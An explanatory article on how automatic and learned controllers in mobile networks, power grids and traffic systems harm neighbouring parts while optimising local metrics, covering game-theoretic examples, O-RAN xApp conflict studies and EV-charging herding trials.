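# Side effects on coupled infrastructure when AI controllers optimise their own part

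## What does it mean for one controller to harm its neighbours?

Mobile networks, power grids, road systems and shared computing clusters run largely on automatic control. A controller is a program or device that repeatedly measures part of a system and adjusts it toward a goal. Examples include a thermostat and the software that sets the angle of a mobile antenna or the length of a green light. Operators usually judge each controller on a local metric, a measure of how well its own part performs, such as the signal quality in one cell or the queue at one junction. Local metrics are practical because sensors at a junction can measure its queue, so the controller can change the light without data from the whole city.

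However, the parts are rarely separate. Coupling is a physical or logical link through which an action in one part changes conditions in another. Radio waves cross cell boundaries, and cars that leave one junction arrive at the next. A logical link can be as simple as a shared setting. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (2026) describes how, when two functions in a mobile network write different values to the same parameter, the later value replaces the earlier one without notice.

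Through such links, a controller can improve its own metric while harming others. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit to others that the decision-maker's own objective does not include. *Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) applies the idea to optimising software. In its example, a company assigns time slots at the water cooler, which shortens the queue but also reduces the informal talk that colleagues relied on to work together. AI-safety researchers use the term side effect for a change that an agent causes but that its objective does not specify or measure.

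A controller can harm its neighbours without being faulty. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026), a review of AI-run telecom networks, describes one controller that raises throughput and consumes more resources while another saves energy by withdrawing resources. Each decision is reasonable locally, but together they can make service worse.

### Rule-based, optimising and learned controllers

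Controllers differ widely in how they choose actions. Aschidamini, Pavlovic and colleagues (2025) classify heating controls in *Comprehensive Review on the Control of Heat Pumps for Energy Flexibility*, and their categories also apply to other infrastructure. A rule-based controller follows instructions an engineer wrote in advance, such as heating a tank whenever the water falls below a set temperature, and does not search for the best action. An optimising controller has a mathematical model of the system and computes the action that scores best under that model. One common form, model predictive control, uses a predictive model to choose actions over a future period.

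A learned controller gets its rule from training on data or from trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the controller tries actions and adjusts itself to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) compares this approach with model predictive control for home energy. Model predictive control takes a lot of work to build because it needs an accurate physical model and the right sensors, and it does not correct that model when its predictions are poor. Reinforcement learning improves with experience on the real system, but it often needs impractically long training first and usually produces a neural network whose decisions are hard to interpret.

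Much of the field evidence about harm between controllers comes from systems that use fixed rules or ordinary optimising software. A result about one kind of controller may not hold for another, whether it comes from the field, a simulation or a proof.

### Two controllers, worked through

Two controllers each choose an effort *x*, which might stand for transmission power or for the rate at which a junction releases cars. Effort *x* brings a controller a gain of 10*x* − *x*² and costs the other controller 6*x*. The first controller's payoff is therefore

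10*x*₁ − *x*₁² − 6*x*₂

and the second's is the same with the subscripts exchanged.

The first controller cannot influence *x*₂, so the last term is a fixed loss for it. It can only maximise 10*x*₁ − *x*₁². The slope of that expression is 10 − 2*x*₁, which is zero at *x*₁ = 5. The same calculation for the second controller gives *x*₂ = 5. Each controller then gains 50 − 25 = 25, loses 30 because of its neighbour's effort, and ends at −5.

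This outcome is an equilibrium, a state in which no controller can improve its own metric by changing only its own action. It is also hard to change, because 5 is the best choice for each controller whatever the other does. We find the joint optimum, the set of actions with the best total result for all parts together, by adding the two payoffs. Each effort contributes 10*x* − *x*² − 6*x*, or 4*x* − *x*², to the total, which is largest at *x* = 2. Both controllers then get 20 − 4 − 12 = 4.

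| First effort | Second effort | First payoff | Second payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 25 | −30 | −5 |
| 2 | 5 | −14 | 13 | −1 |
| 5 | 5 | −5 | −5 | −10 |

If both controllers do nothing, both get 0, so two controllers that each optimise perfectly do worse than two that are switched off. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *D3C* that fixed individual incentives can lead to outcomes that are poor for every individual as well as for the group. Restraint by one controller alone does not help. In the fourth row of the table, a controller that cuts its effort to 2 while its neighbour stays at 5 falls from −5 to −14, and the neighbour benefits.

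The size of the harm depends on how strong the coupling is. If we replace the 6 with a variable *c*, each controller still picks 5 and ends with 25 − 5*c*. At *c* = 1 both get 20, against 20.25 at the joint optimum, a difference few operators would care about. At *c* = 5 the local optimum is worth the same as doing nothing, and above that it is worth less. To tell whether local control does serious harm, we therefore have to measure how strongly two parts are linked, not just show that a link exists.

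It also matters how much of the damage comes back to the controller that causes it. *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio* (2026) compares several kinds of coupling among simulated learning agents. In one, the agents stand in a ring, and an action that benefits the agent taking it is a nuisance to the next agents along. Agents that learn only from their own reward settle into a tragedy of the commons, where they all take the action and all suffer from it. Agents whose learning signal includes their neighbourhood reach the best joint outcome. In another set-up, agents that pick the same resource share its value, so an agent that crowds a popular resource bears part of the harm through its own reward.

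### The price of anarchy

Game theorists' standard measure of the loss from uncoordinated choices is the price of anarchy, which is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. A value of 1 means that nothing is lost. According to *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017), Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced the measure in 1999 and Papadimitriou named it two years later.

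Roughgarden (2020), in *Resource Augmentation*, gives the usual example of two roads between the same two places. Travel time on the first road is always 1. On the second it is *x*, the share of all traffic using that road. As long as anyone uses the first road, the second is faster, so at equilibrium everybody takes the second road and the total travel time is 1. A planner would split the traffic evenly, giving half the travellers a travel time of 1 and the other half ½, for a total of ¾. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by ¾, or 4/3.

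For networks whose costs rise linearly with traffic, 4/3 is also the highest possible ratio. Steeper costs can push it higher. If the second road costs *x*¹⁰, which stays close to zero until the road is almost full, the equilibrium cost is still 1, but a planner can reduce the total to about 0.28 by diverting roughly a fifth of the traffic. The ratio is then about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the exponent rises. Infrastructure that runs close to capacity may well resemble the steep case. Real networks can also do much better than the worst case. *When is selfish routing bad?* cites an estimate for Singapore that puts the upper bound on the ratio between 1.11 and 1.22.

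The measure only works with costs, or at least with quantities that are always positive. *Computer Science and Game Theory*, a survey of the field, states this assumption when it defines the ratio in terms of welfare. The two-controller example violates the assumption because the total is −10 at the equilibrium and 8 at the joint optimum, and −10 divided by 8 does not measure anything useful. Adding a constant to make all the numbers positive doesn't help, because the ratio then depends on the constant. If each controller's cost is 20 minus its payoff, the costs are 25 at the equilibrium and 16 at the optimum, and the ratio is 1.56. If it is 100 minus the payoff, the costs are 105 and 96, and the ratio is 1.09. In such cases the difference, here 9 per controller, is the safer figure. Gemp and colleagues also replace the ratio with a difference when they adapt their method to losses that can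 be negative.

A total also doesn't show which districts lose. If a change gives one district a large benefit and another a small loss, the total rises, and the joint optimum may include that change. Gemp and colleagues therefore derive a second version of their measure, which takes the largest loss that any single agent bears.

### Three routes by which harm travels

Harm can pass directly from one part to the next without the neighbour reacting, as in the two-controller example. Antenna tilt is another example, since it affects both the antenna's own cell and the surrounding cells. Mendo, Outes-Carnero and colleagues (2023) noted this in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Common Policy for Antenna Tilt Optimization*, where they trained controllers to adjust tilt.

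Controllers can also cause harm by herding, which happens when many of them react to one signal in the same way. Each does almost no damage alone; the damage comes from many acting at the same moment. *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks* (2026) simulates a rural German power line on which optimising schedulers move electric car and heat pump demand into the cheapest hours and create a new peak. An operator who tested one of these devices alone would not find the problem.

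Finally, two controllers can react to each other in a loop. A Caltech textbook page defines feedback as the interaction of two or more dynamical systems that each influence the other. Suppose a voltage is 10 units too low and a controller corrects 1.2 times the error it measures at every step. Alone, it overshoots by 2 units, then falls short by 0.4, and soon settles. If two identical controllers act on the same line at the same time, they together correct 2.4 times the error. The voltage goes from 10 too low to 14 too high, then 19.6 too low, and the swings grow until some limit stops them, even though each controller passed its own test. The idea of an equilibrium is of little help here, because the swings cause the harm and the system never settles.

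An event of this type occurred on a real grid in November 2021, when battery inverters at two power plants on the Hawaiian island of Kaua'i oscillated against those at two others for about a minute. *Analysis of November 21, 2021, Kaua'i Island Power System 18–20 Hz Oscillations* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the event from recordings.

### What learning adds, and what stays the same

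The inverters on Kaua'i used fixed control settings and did no learning. When an oil plant supplying 60.6% of the island's load failed, the batteries reacted within 50 milliseconds and stopped the fall in frequency. But at two of the plants, engineers had chosen aggressive settings to meet the utility's requirement for a fast reaction, and Dong and colleagues found that this speed weakened the damping of the oscillation. In their simulation, lowering one setting from 0.15 to 0.10 at those two plants removed the swings. They left the root cause for further study, so the settings may not be the whole explanation. Still, engineers have long seen requirements on individual parts cause side effects in the whole system.

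A learned controller searches more thoroughly than a hand-written rule, which exploits a gap in the metric only if its author happened to write it that way. The learned controller tries many actions and keeps whatever scores well, including actions that score well because they shift harm onto something the metric omits. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this mathematically, assuming that people value several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the objective counts only some. They prove that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because as long as one is above its minimum, the optimiser can reduce it slightly to increase an attribute that counts.

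The gains may still outweigh the losses, but a second theorem gives the conditions under which they cannot, so that true value can fall without limit. Roughly, the omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and no feasible state may offset unlimited losses in one attribute with unlimited gains in another.

These proofs don't depend on how the optimiser works, so they cover conventional solvers as well as neural networks. They also assume an objective that always rises with more of what it counts. Many local metrics level off, as in the two-controller example, where each controller stops at 5 because further effort wouldn't raise its own score. Without the − *x*² term, each controller would increase its effort to the hardware's limit, and every unit would lower its neighbour's score by 6. The theorems are therefore better read as a warning about open-ended metrics than as a forecast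 for every junction or cell.

Learning also makes conflicts harder to foresee. Engineers can compare two written rules before they install them, but Belter and Głąbowski point out that the internal representations of learned models are hard to analyse in this way. Several learners in one network also keep changing one another's conditions. In the usual independent set-up, as *CoordLight* (2026) explains for traffic signals, each learner treats the others as part of its surroundings and pursues its own reward greedily, which often leads to poor joint results. According to Garrido-Merchán's *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), treating the others this way is correct while their policies stay fixed but fails once they are learning too.

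The two controllers end up at −5 whether a rule fixes effort at 5, a solver computes it or a learner discovers it, because the incentives are the same. Garrido-Merchán makes the same point about the two roads, where a gap of 4/3 between independent learners and a planner means the system is working as its designers specified. Changing the payoffs can close that gap, but a better optimiser will not. The 4/3 ceiling for straight-line costs also applies to the average result of "no-regret" learners, which in the long run do at least as well as the best single fixed action. Engineers can also leave the objective alone and add a shield, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would break a safety condition.

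Controllers that learn independently can still work well together. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) placed a learned signal controller at each of 13 simulated junctions in a row. The controllers were independent, linked only by the groups of vehicles that passed from one junction to the next. The results suggest that they can coordinate well enough to come close to the theoretical optimum.

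## How can tuning one mobile cell worsen the cells around it?

A mobile network divides an area into cells, each with its own antenna. Neighbouring cells often use the same frequencies because spectrum is scarce, so a phone near a border receives the neighbour's signal along with its own cell's. The signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR) measures how clearly a phone receives the wanted signal. It is the power of that signal divided by the combined power of interfering signals and background noise, and a higher ratio allows a higher data rate. When a cell sends more power towards its own users, their SINR improves, but the same power may interfere with phones in neighbouring cells.

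### Antenna tilt and uplink power

Operators can remotely change the vertical angle of an antenna's beam. Pointing the beam slightly higher brings more power to the outer part of the cell, which improves the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR) for users there, but it also causes more interference for phones in the next cell. Pointing the beam lower reduces this interference but can leave the cell's own outer users with too little signal. Mendo and colleagues describe this trade-off as hard to estimate because it differs from case to case.

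The uplink, the connection from phone to base station, has a similar problem. The operator sets a target for the power that the cell receives from a phone on each resource block, the small unit of spectrum a cell assigns to a user. A higher target makes phones transmit more strongly. Their own base station receives them more clearly, but nearby base stations also pick up the stronger signals and have more trouble receiving their own phones.

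Suppose two phones are on opposite sides of the border between two cells. Each receives 4 units of power from its own cell and 1 unit from the other, and background noise is negligible, so both have an SINR of 4. If the first cell doubles the power it sends towards the border, its phone's SINR rises to 8 and the other phone's falls to 4 ÷ 2 = 2. If the second cell then does the same, both phones are back at 4 and both cells use twice as much power.

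The loss is smaller when there is more background noise. With 10 units of noise, the second phone's ratio falls from 4 ÷ 11 = 0.36 to 4 ÷ 12 = 0.33, a loss of 8% instead of half. Dense city networks tend to be closer to the noise-free case, and large rural cells to the noisy one.

In *xDiff*, Yan, Zeng and Hou measured the effect over the air in a laboratory, with two small cells and two ordinary smartphones. Neither cell used a learned controller in this first test. When the cells used separate frequency bands, both phones had stable connections with delays of about 1 millisecond. When the cells shared a band and each allocated its resource blocks independently, one phone's connection became unstable, with delays of up to 5 seconds. Giving each cell its own half of the resource blocks made both connections stable again. In a test with three cells, two of the three phones lost their connection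 as demand for data rose.

The antennas in the laboratory stood only a few metres apart, so the interference was probably stronger than in most networks. Yan and colleagues repeated part of the work in a building, with about 18 metres and thick concrete walls between antennas. Interference was weaker there, and a learned program that coordinated the cells improved data rates only slightly. In the laboratory, a fixed rule that permanently gave each of three cells a third of the spectrum failed to meet the phones' demand.

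### Tilt controllers with and without neighbour data

In a 2023 simulation study, Mendo and colleagues, all at Ericsson, directly tested what happens when tilt controllers ignore their neighbours. A reinforcement-learning agent controls the antenna tilt of each cell and, at every step, raises it by one degree, lowers it by one degree or leaves it alone. All agents share one neural network, so experience from one cell immediately changes how the others behave. The network's inputs include the antenna's height and current tilt, measures of poor coverage and overlap with other cells, and congestion in the cell and its neighbours.

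The reward starts from a score for the cell and its surroundings:

*M* = 1 + 0.5 × (*G* + *G*ₙ − *C* − *C*ₙ)

*G* is the cell's "good traffic", the share of its traffic with both a strong enough signal and a high enough SINR. *C* is its congestion rate. *G*ₙ and *C*ₙ are averages of the same quantities over the closest neighbours. Neighbours that overlap more with the cell weigh more in the average, and the overlap depends on how often phones in the cell also report the neighbour's signal. The agent's reward is the relative change in this score after its action, multiplied by 1,000 to help training:

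*R* = 1000 × (*M*after − *M*before) ÷ *M*before

Suppose a new tilt raises a cell's good traffic from 0.70 to 0.76 but lowers the neighbours' average from 0.70 to 0.60, with no congestion anywhere. The score falls from 1.70 to 1.68 and the reward is about −12, so the agent learns to avoid the change. Without the two neighbour terms, the score rises from 1.35 to 1.38 and the reward is about +22. The neighbour terms are one example of rewarding controllers partly for their neighbours' results, a general method that a later section covers.

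The agents optimise only the immediate reward. Mendo and colleagues chose this because they would not accept a temporary loss of service in return for a later gain.

The researchers trained the agents on a regular grid of 57 cells. The agents tuned the 21 inner cells while the 36 outer ones kept their tilt. Each of the 500 training episodes lasted 20 steps and began with new random values for antenna height, tilt, traffic, frequency and the distance between sites. The researchers then tested the agents in 300 new episodes on a larger grid of 273 cells, of which the agents tuned 183. They compared the agents with a rule-based controller for the same task (the expert system) and with agents that had no neighbour data in their inputs or their reward. The table gives the average improvement by the end of an episode.

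| Measure | Expert system | Agents without neighbour data | Agents with neighbour data | With neighbour data, still learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good traffic | 16.3% | 27.6% | 31.6% | 32.4% |
| Traffic with good coverage | 13.3% | 14.7% | 17.6% | 18.4% |
| Traffic with good quality | 14.0% | 24.8% | 27.4% | 27.7% |

According to the paper's text, the gain in good traffic was "70.0% higher" with neighbour data than without it. But in the table the gain is 31.6 with the data and 27.6 without, which is only about 14% higher. The 70% may instead compare the agents without neighbour data to the expert system, since 27.6 is 69% more than the expert system's 16.3.

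Ignoring the neighbours therefore reduced the improvement by 4 percentage points, but it did not make the network worse than before. Mendo and colleagues suggest this may be because the quality measure depends on SINR, which already includes interference from neighbouring cells. However, SINR covers only the interference a cell receives, not the interference it causes. The coverage measure has no such built-in information about neighbours, and adding neighbour data made a larger relative difference there, about 20% compared with 10% for quality. The results are averages over the network, so some cells may have lost service even though the network as a whole improved.

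The test also favours the agents in some ways. The same simulator produced the training and test networks, both were regular grids, and users were spread evenly. Because the researchers removed neighbour data from the inputs and the reward together, we can't tell which removal mattered more.

For the agents that continued to learn during the test, the improvement in good traffic peaked at 34.0% after 14 steps and then fell to 32.4%. By that time most cells had reached their best tilt, and the agents may have kept adjusting it back and forth around that point. Mendo and colleagues think training on these adjustments can make the neural network forget what it had learned, and they recommend finding a way to detect when a cell should stop learning.

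Researchers have since extended learned tuning to more settings. *Site-Specific Cell Shaping* (2026) reviews methods that adjust tilt and beam width together. One of these methods trains many agents offline, then lets a single agent continue learning in operation. Aumayr and colleagues add a shield to learned tilt control, which a later section describes.

### Conflicts between programs in an open network

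Increasingly, several programs control tilt and power at the same time. In an open radio access network (O-RAN), operators can combine equipment and software from different companies. A central controller hosts programs called xApps, which adjust the network at intervals of 10 milliseconds to 1 second. One xApp might save energy while another balances load between cells. Slower programs, called rApps, act at intervals longer than a second.

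The O-RAN Alliance, the industry body that writes the specifications, distinguishes three kinds of conflict between such programs. Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh (2025), in *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler*, give examples of each:

- In a direct conflict, two xApps set the same parameter differently. One raises a cell's transmission power to help users at the edge while the other lowers it to reduce interference.
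- In an indirect conflict, two xApps change different parameters that affect the same measure. One changes the rule for when phones switch cells and the other changes the antenna's tilt, and both move the effective border of the cell.
- In an implicit conflict, the xApps pursue different measures through different parameters, and the link between them is not obvious beforehand. One switches off radio units to save energy while another tries to guarantee capacity for video.

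Papers differ on how to separate indirect conflicts from implicit ones. *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) calls a conflict indirect if the dependency is observable and implicit if it is not. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) treats a conflict as implicit when a measured effect is missing from the list of known ones. Under either definition, a program can check for direct conflicts in advance, while implicit ones are usually discovered only after service has worsened.

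In a common example of conflict, two programs pass a phone back and forth between cells. A phone normally switches to a neighbouring cell when that cell's signal exceeds its current one by some margin for a certain time. Load-balancing software can add an offset to a cell's signal in this comparison so that phones switch to it sooner. Suppose the margin is 2 decibels and a phone receives cell A 3 decibels more strongly than cell B. If a load-balancing program gives B an offset of 6 decibels because A is full, B counts as 3 decibels stronger and the phone switches to it. If a second program then removes the offset because too many switches fail, A is again 3 decibels ahead and the phone switches back, even though it has stayed in the same place and neither signal has changed. O-RAN SC's *Conflict Management via E2 Guidance* (2023), a design from the open-source project that builds O-RAN software,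 uses a similar case to explain why the network needs a conflict manager.

These conflicts overlap with harm between cells, but the two problems are distinct. Two xApps can disagree about the power of an isolated cell, and then only that cell's users suffer. One xApp can also raise a cell's power and harm the next cell. That is not a conflict in the O-RAN sense, because no second program has issued a command, so a detector that compares commands would miss it. The passed-back user is an example of both problems, since two programs disagree and both cells are affected. *COMIX* (Giannopoulos, Spantideas and colleagues, 2025) also describes conflicts between xApps on separate central controllers that manage neighbouring parts of the network.

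### Priority rules and learned resolution

The simplest remedy is to rank the programs. *xApp Distillation* (Erdol, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the O-RAN Alliance proposes handling direct conflicts by applying one xApp's action and ignoring the other's. For indirect conflicts, the system monitors performance and reverses an action if service gets worse, so users experience the harm before the action is reversed.

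In the 2023 design by O-RAN SC, an xApp can query the conflict manager about whether a planned change is safe. The manager then checks whether another program has recently set the same parameter for the same user. The design handles only direct conflicts, and an xApp can send its command without querying the manager first.

Adamczyk and Kliks (2026), in *ACCoRD*, compared priority rules with a learned resolver in a simulated network of eight base stations and between 57 and 100 phones. One xApp balanced load by changing the offset described above. The other changed the margin and the waiting time to prevent failed and repeated switches. The resolver, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, could respond to each conflict by accepting or rejecting each proposed change, or by moving the setting one step up or down. Its reward was based on dropped connections, blocked calls and users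 passed back and forth across the whole network, so improving one cell by worsening its neighbour did not automatically increase the reward.

The researchers scored each method by a weighted count of the same three events, in which a dropped connection or blocked call counted eight times as much as a back-and-forth switch. The table shows each method's average score as a change relative to a network with no conflict management, so negative numbers are better.

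| Number of phones | Priority to stable switching | Priority to load balancing | Learned resolver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | −3.6% | +9.1% | −1.7% |
| 76 | −2.7% | +5.7% | −5.1% |
| 100 | −2.6% | +3.3% | −5.8% |

At every level of traffic, giving priority to the wrong program was worse than doing nothing. Giving priority to the right program worked better than the learned resolver in the quietest network, but only about half as well as the resolver in the busiest. An operator who knows which program to favour may therefore not need a learned resolver when traffic is light.

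In one medium-traffic run, the resolver rejected every change to the offset, and in nearly 64% of conflicts it rejected all the proposed changes. Much of the benefit thus came from stopping the two programs from acting. Adamczyk and Kliks accept that these rejections may block useful adjustments, and attribute them to a reward that heavily penalises disruption.

Cinemre and colleagues' scheduler, also trained by reinforcement learning, decides which xApps should be active at a given time instead of judging their individual commands. In a simulation with one xApp for power and one for resource blocks, it achieved the highest total data rate when it could choose from a larger pool of programs. The xApps don't need to be retrained, which matters when they come from different companies.

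### Predicting conflicts from profiles

Operators prefer to know about a conflict before they install a program. The PACIFISTA system by Brach del Prever and colleagues runs each program in a test environment and records how the program sets its parameters and what service it gives users. It compares the records of two programs and scores the severity of their conflict from 0 to 1, based on the area between their distribution curves. If the severity exceeds the operator's chosen tolerance, the system does not install the lower-priority program.

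The tests used a wireless network emulator with one base station and six phones. In one, a program for high data rates and a program for saving energy both controlled how many resource blocks a group of users received. The allocation swung up and down, and neither program reached its goal. The data rate was about 50% lower than with the first program alone, and resource use was higher than with the second alone. In another comparison, the same pair reduced the data rate by 32%, and a pair with similar settings reduced it by 16%. With a severity tolerance of 0.25, the system would have allowed the similar pair (0.21) and blocked the other (0.59).

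These programs were simple stand-ins for learned controllers. Every quarter of a second, each drew a new allocation at random around a fixed average. Brach del Prever and colleagues also profiled three xApps trained by reinforcement learning, which had the same goals but controlled different settings. The conflicts among these xApps were generally small. This suggests that opposed goals contributed more to the losses than automation itself, although the comparison covers only a few programs.

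Some disagreements did no harm, or even helped another group of users. One program gave users who needed short delays 51% more resource blocks than another program did, and the data waiting for them fell by 84%, but it gave fewer blocks to users who needed high data rates. An operator therefore has to decide whose service matters before it can interpret a severity score.

Profiles also have to match the conditions in which the programs will run. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) makes this point about pre-installation remedies in general, since they rely on offline profiles, resource estimates or similar prepared information. Adamczyk and Kliks object that blocking a program also deprives the operator of its benefits. A more basic limit, for harm between cells, is that the PACIFISTA experiments used only one base station,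 so they could not show what happens to a neighbouring one.

### Merging programs or testing them on a copy

Merging control programs (xApps) into one removes the conflict between them. Erdol and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two xApps that both controlled cell switching. One also controlled resource blocks, and the other also controlled transmission power. They recorded both xApps' decisions and trained a third model to imitate them, a process called distillation. The merged model controlled all three settings.

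In a simulated area of 250 by 250 metres, the merged model reduced outages by 83.3% compared with xApps trained as a team, at a required rate of 10 megabits per second. At 50 megabits per second, it reduced them by 33.3% compared with xApps trained separately. In both comparisons, the unmerged xApps were subject to the O-RAN rule that applies one action and discards the other. All of them used the same reward, which favoured fair data rates across users, so the tests did not involve a real conflict between goals. Cinemre and colleagues say that the method depends on good original xApps and a lot of recorded data, and that operators may have to repeat it when conditions change.

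Another approach keeps the programs separate but tests their proposals on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network. Giannopoulos and colleagues did this in COMIX with two learned xApps that both set transmission power, one for the highest data rate and one for energy efficiency. The twin calculated the result of each proposal, and a rule chosen by the operator selected the better one. Without this step, the latest command replaced the earlier one. Over 200 simulated episodes, testing saved power under all five selection rules, but it raised the total data rate only when the rule was to maximise that rate. Giannopoulos and colleagues note that such a rule can favour proposals that give very high rates to users near the antennas and too low a rate to many others.

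The twin has to be accurate for this to work. Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026), in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, simulated a twin that gradually stops matching the network. They measured regret, which is how far a choice falls short of the best possible one on a score combining data rate and power use. When the twin was off by 10 decibels, a factor of ten in power, a system that always followed it had a regret of 11.19, while their own system had a regret of 0.55. Their system compares the twin's predictions with what happens on the network and, if the error grows too large, switches to the best action it has already observed there.

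This safeguard needs no training, but it must be calibrated first, and it depends on the best setting staying roughly constant. If traffic shifts quickly, an action that worked an hour ago may no longer be a good fallback.

### Language models as conflict detectors

In the recent paper *Open RAN Conflict Agents*, Kwon and Zhang use a language model to help detect conflicts. They first estimate how strongly each setting, such as tilt or power, affects each measure of service under known conditions. When conditions change, the language model takes about 33 seconds to estimate how these effects are likely to shift, using formulas from communication theory and passages it retrieves from technical specifications. A much faster calculation then uses the new estimates to approve or reject each change an xApp requests.

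ORCA was tested in a simulator with two base stations and up to 100 phones. Across 32 sets of unfamiliar conditions, its error in estimating the relative importance of the settings was 60.7% lower than that of extrapolation from known conditions. Its error in estimating the size of their effects was 65.1% lower than that of a language model without the structured steps. Both figures measure how well ORCA estimates effects, which does not guarantee better service.

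Kwon and Zhang also found that PACIFISTA's profiles carried over poorly to unfamiliar conditions. Two programs that behaved almost identically in one environment behaved differently in another. In one such case, an xApp requested more power and more resource blocks to raise data rates, which could have harmed users who needed short delays. PACIFISTA accepted both changes, and a second prediction method rejected both. ORCA accepted the extra power but rejected the extra resource blocks.

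ORCA could approve changes that harm neighbouring cells because it checks service only in the cells that an xApp controls and treats influences between cells as part of the environment. If an xApp controls only cell A, ORCA can approve a power increase because it helps A, without calculating the interference in cell B. An operator could avoid this by including the neighbours' service measures in the check, as ORCA already does when one xApp controls both cells.

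### Evidence from live networks

None of the results above comes from a live network. The earlier conflict studies compared in *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (2026) include a worked example, simulations and laboratory set-ups with one or three commercial phones. There appears to be no published field measurement of how much a learned tilt or power controller has harmed neighbouring cells, although operators may have unpublished data.

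Some studies come closer to normal operation. Mendo and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Vannella and colleagues used recorded data from a real network to learn a tilt policy. Learning from records avoids experiments on paying customers, but the result depends heavily on how varied the recorded settings were. Almohammedi and colleagues describe a demonstration with software from several companies, in which an energy-saving rApp and a traffic-steering xApp needed careful coordination to avoid worsening service for users.

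## Why can car chargers that each save money create a new peak?

Many electricity suppliers charge less at night, when demand is low. *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs* (Samende, Akshaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a British trial in which the lowest prices typically ran from 23:30 to 05:30. A smart charger waits until these hours to charge the car. Often an aggregator, a company that controls many customers' devices, sets the schedule. The delay relieves the evening peak but makes many cars charge at once. Unlike harm between mobile cells, this kind of herding is visible in data from real homes.

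### Why each household's choice is correct

British night tariffs charge about 9 pence per kilowatt-hour off-peak and 33 pence at peak times, according to Energy Systems Catapult's *Innovative demand management for Net Zero networks*. Adding 21 kilowatt-hours to a car's battery, which takes three hours at 7 kW, therefore costs £1.89 at night and £6.93 at peak times. The household saves £5.04 by waiting until night, no matter how many of its neighbours charge at the same time.

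But the neighbours share a transformer, which lowers the voltage for a group of homes. Suppose it can carry 315 kVA and the homes use 100 kVA at night without the cars, leaving 215 kVA for charging. If we treat 1 kW as 1 kVA for simplicity, thirty 7 kW chargers draw 210 kVA, which the transformer can carry. Forty chargers that start together draw 280 kVA, bringing the total to 380 kVA, about 21% above the limit.

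There is enough capacity for all forty cars if they take turns. Together they need 840 kWh, and the spare capacity over the six cheap hours is 1,290 kWh. If twenty cars charge from 23:30 to 02:30 and the other twenty from 02:30 to 05:30, charging never exceeds 140 kW and every household still pays £1.89. However, the tariff offers no saving for starting later. Taking turns is harder when prices change every hour, because households pay more if their cars charge outside the cheapest hour.

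A new peak can appear well before the transformer reaches its limit. Hirth (2026), in *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks*, derives the condition for devices that all draw full power in the cheapest hour:

*Xp* > *B*max − *B*c

*X* is the number of devices, *p* is the power of each, *B*max is the old peak and *B*c is the other demand in the cheapest hour. If the evening peak in our example is 250 kVA, 22 chargers are enough to create a new peak, since they need 154 kVA and the gap between *B*max and *B*c is 150 kVA. The condition does not depend on the size of the price difference. As long as waiting saves money, a small discount synchronises the chargers as well as a large one.

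*Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024) notes that transformers can carry up to twice their rated load for short periods, so an overload does not usually cause an immediate power cut. But frequent overloads shorten transformers' lives. This wear is an externality because no single charger's bill includes it. A later section covers how to charge for externalities in general.

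### Trials with real cars

Samende and colleagues recorded car charging in 96 homes, where an aggregator's software optimised each car's schedule around the tariff without any information about the local network. They then used the recordings in simulations of a semi-urban network with 120 homes and an urban one with 205, varying the share of homes with an electric car from 10% to 80%. The charging data therefore come from the field, but the networks, the demand of the other homes and the concentration of cars are simulated.

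At low ownership, charging spread across the cheap hours and had little effect. At about 20 to 30% ownership, a new peak formed around 01:00 that roughly matched the evening peak, and beyond 30% it exceeded the evening peak. At its highest, it was 2.4 times the evening peak in the semi-urban network with a 100 kVA transformer and 4 times in the other three set-ups. Those three included the same semi-urban network with a 315 kVA transformer, and it is unclear why a larger transformer would change the ratio between the two demand peaks.

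Placing the cars near the transformer, far from it or at random made little difference, and the 30% threshold was the same in every set-up. However, the threshold is based on one group of drivers. At 80% ownership the urban network has 164 cars, but the trial covered only 96 homes, so the researchers must have reused some recordings or filled the gap in another way.

Bailey and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 202 electric cars in Alberta, Canada. One group received 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home between 22:00 and 06:00 or between 10:00 and 14:00. A second group received the same reward at any hour but let software make the cars take turns, while still meeting each owner's departure time. A control group kept its flat price. The charging was real, but the researchers again used virtual shared transformers, assigning ten cars to each.

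| Measure | Cheap hours | Managed charging |
|---|---|---|
| Overload outside the cheap hours | −70% | −66% |
| Overload during the cheap hours | +133% | No significant change |
| Average maximum demand, compared with control group | +24% | −17% |

The first two rows compare the estimated effects with overloads before the experiment. The cheap hours make up half the day, and the two changes in the first group almost cancel out. Total overload rose by only about 10%, but demand became more concentrated, and a transformer has to be large enough for the maximum demand.

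Owners overrode the managed schedule in fewer than 1% of cases, but 20 of the 70 cars in the managed group left the experiment, compared with 9 of 70 in the cheap-hours group. Lost connections between the charging app and Tesla's system explain 9 of the 20 departures, but some owners may also have disliked managed charging.

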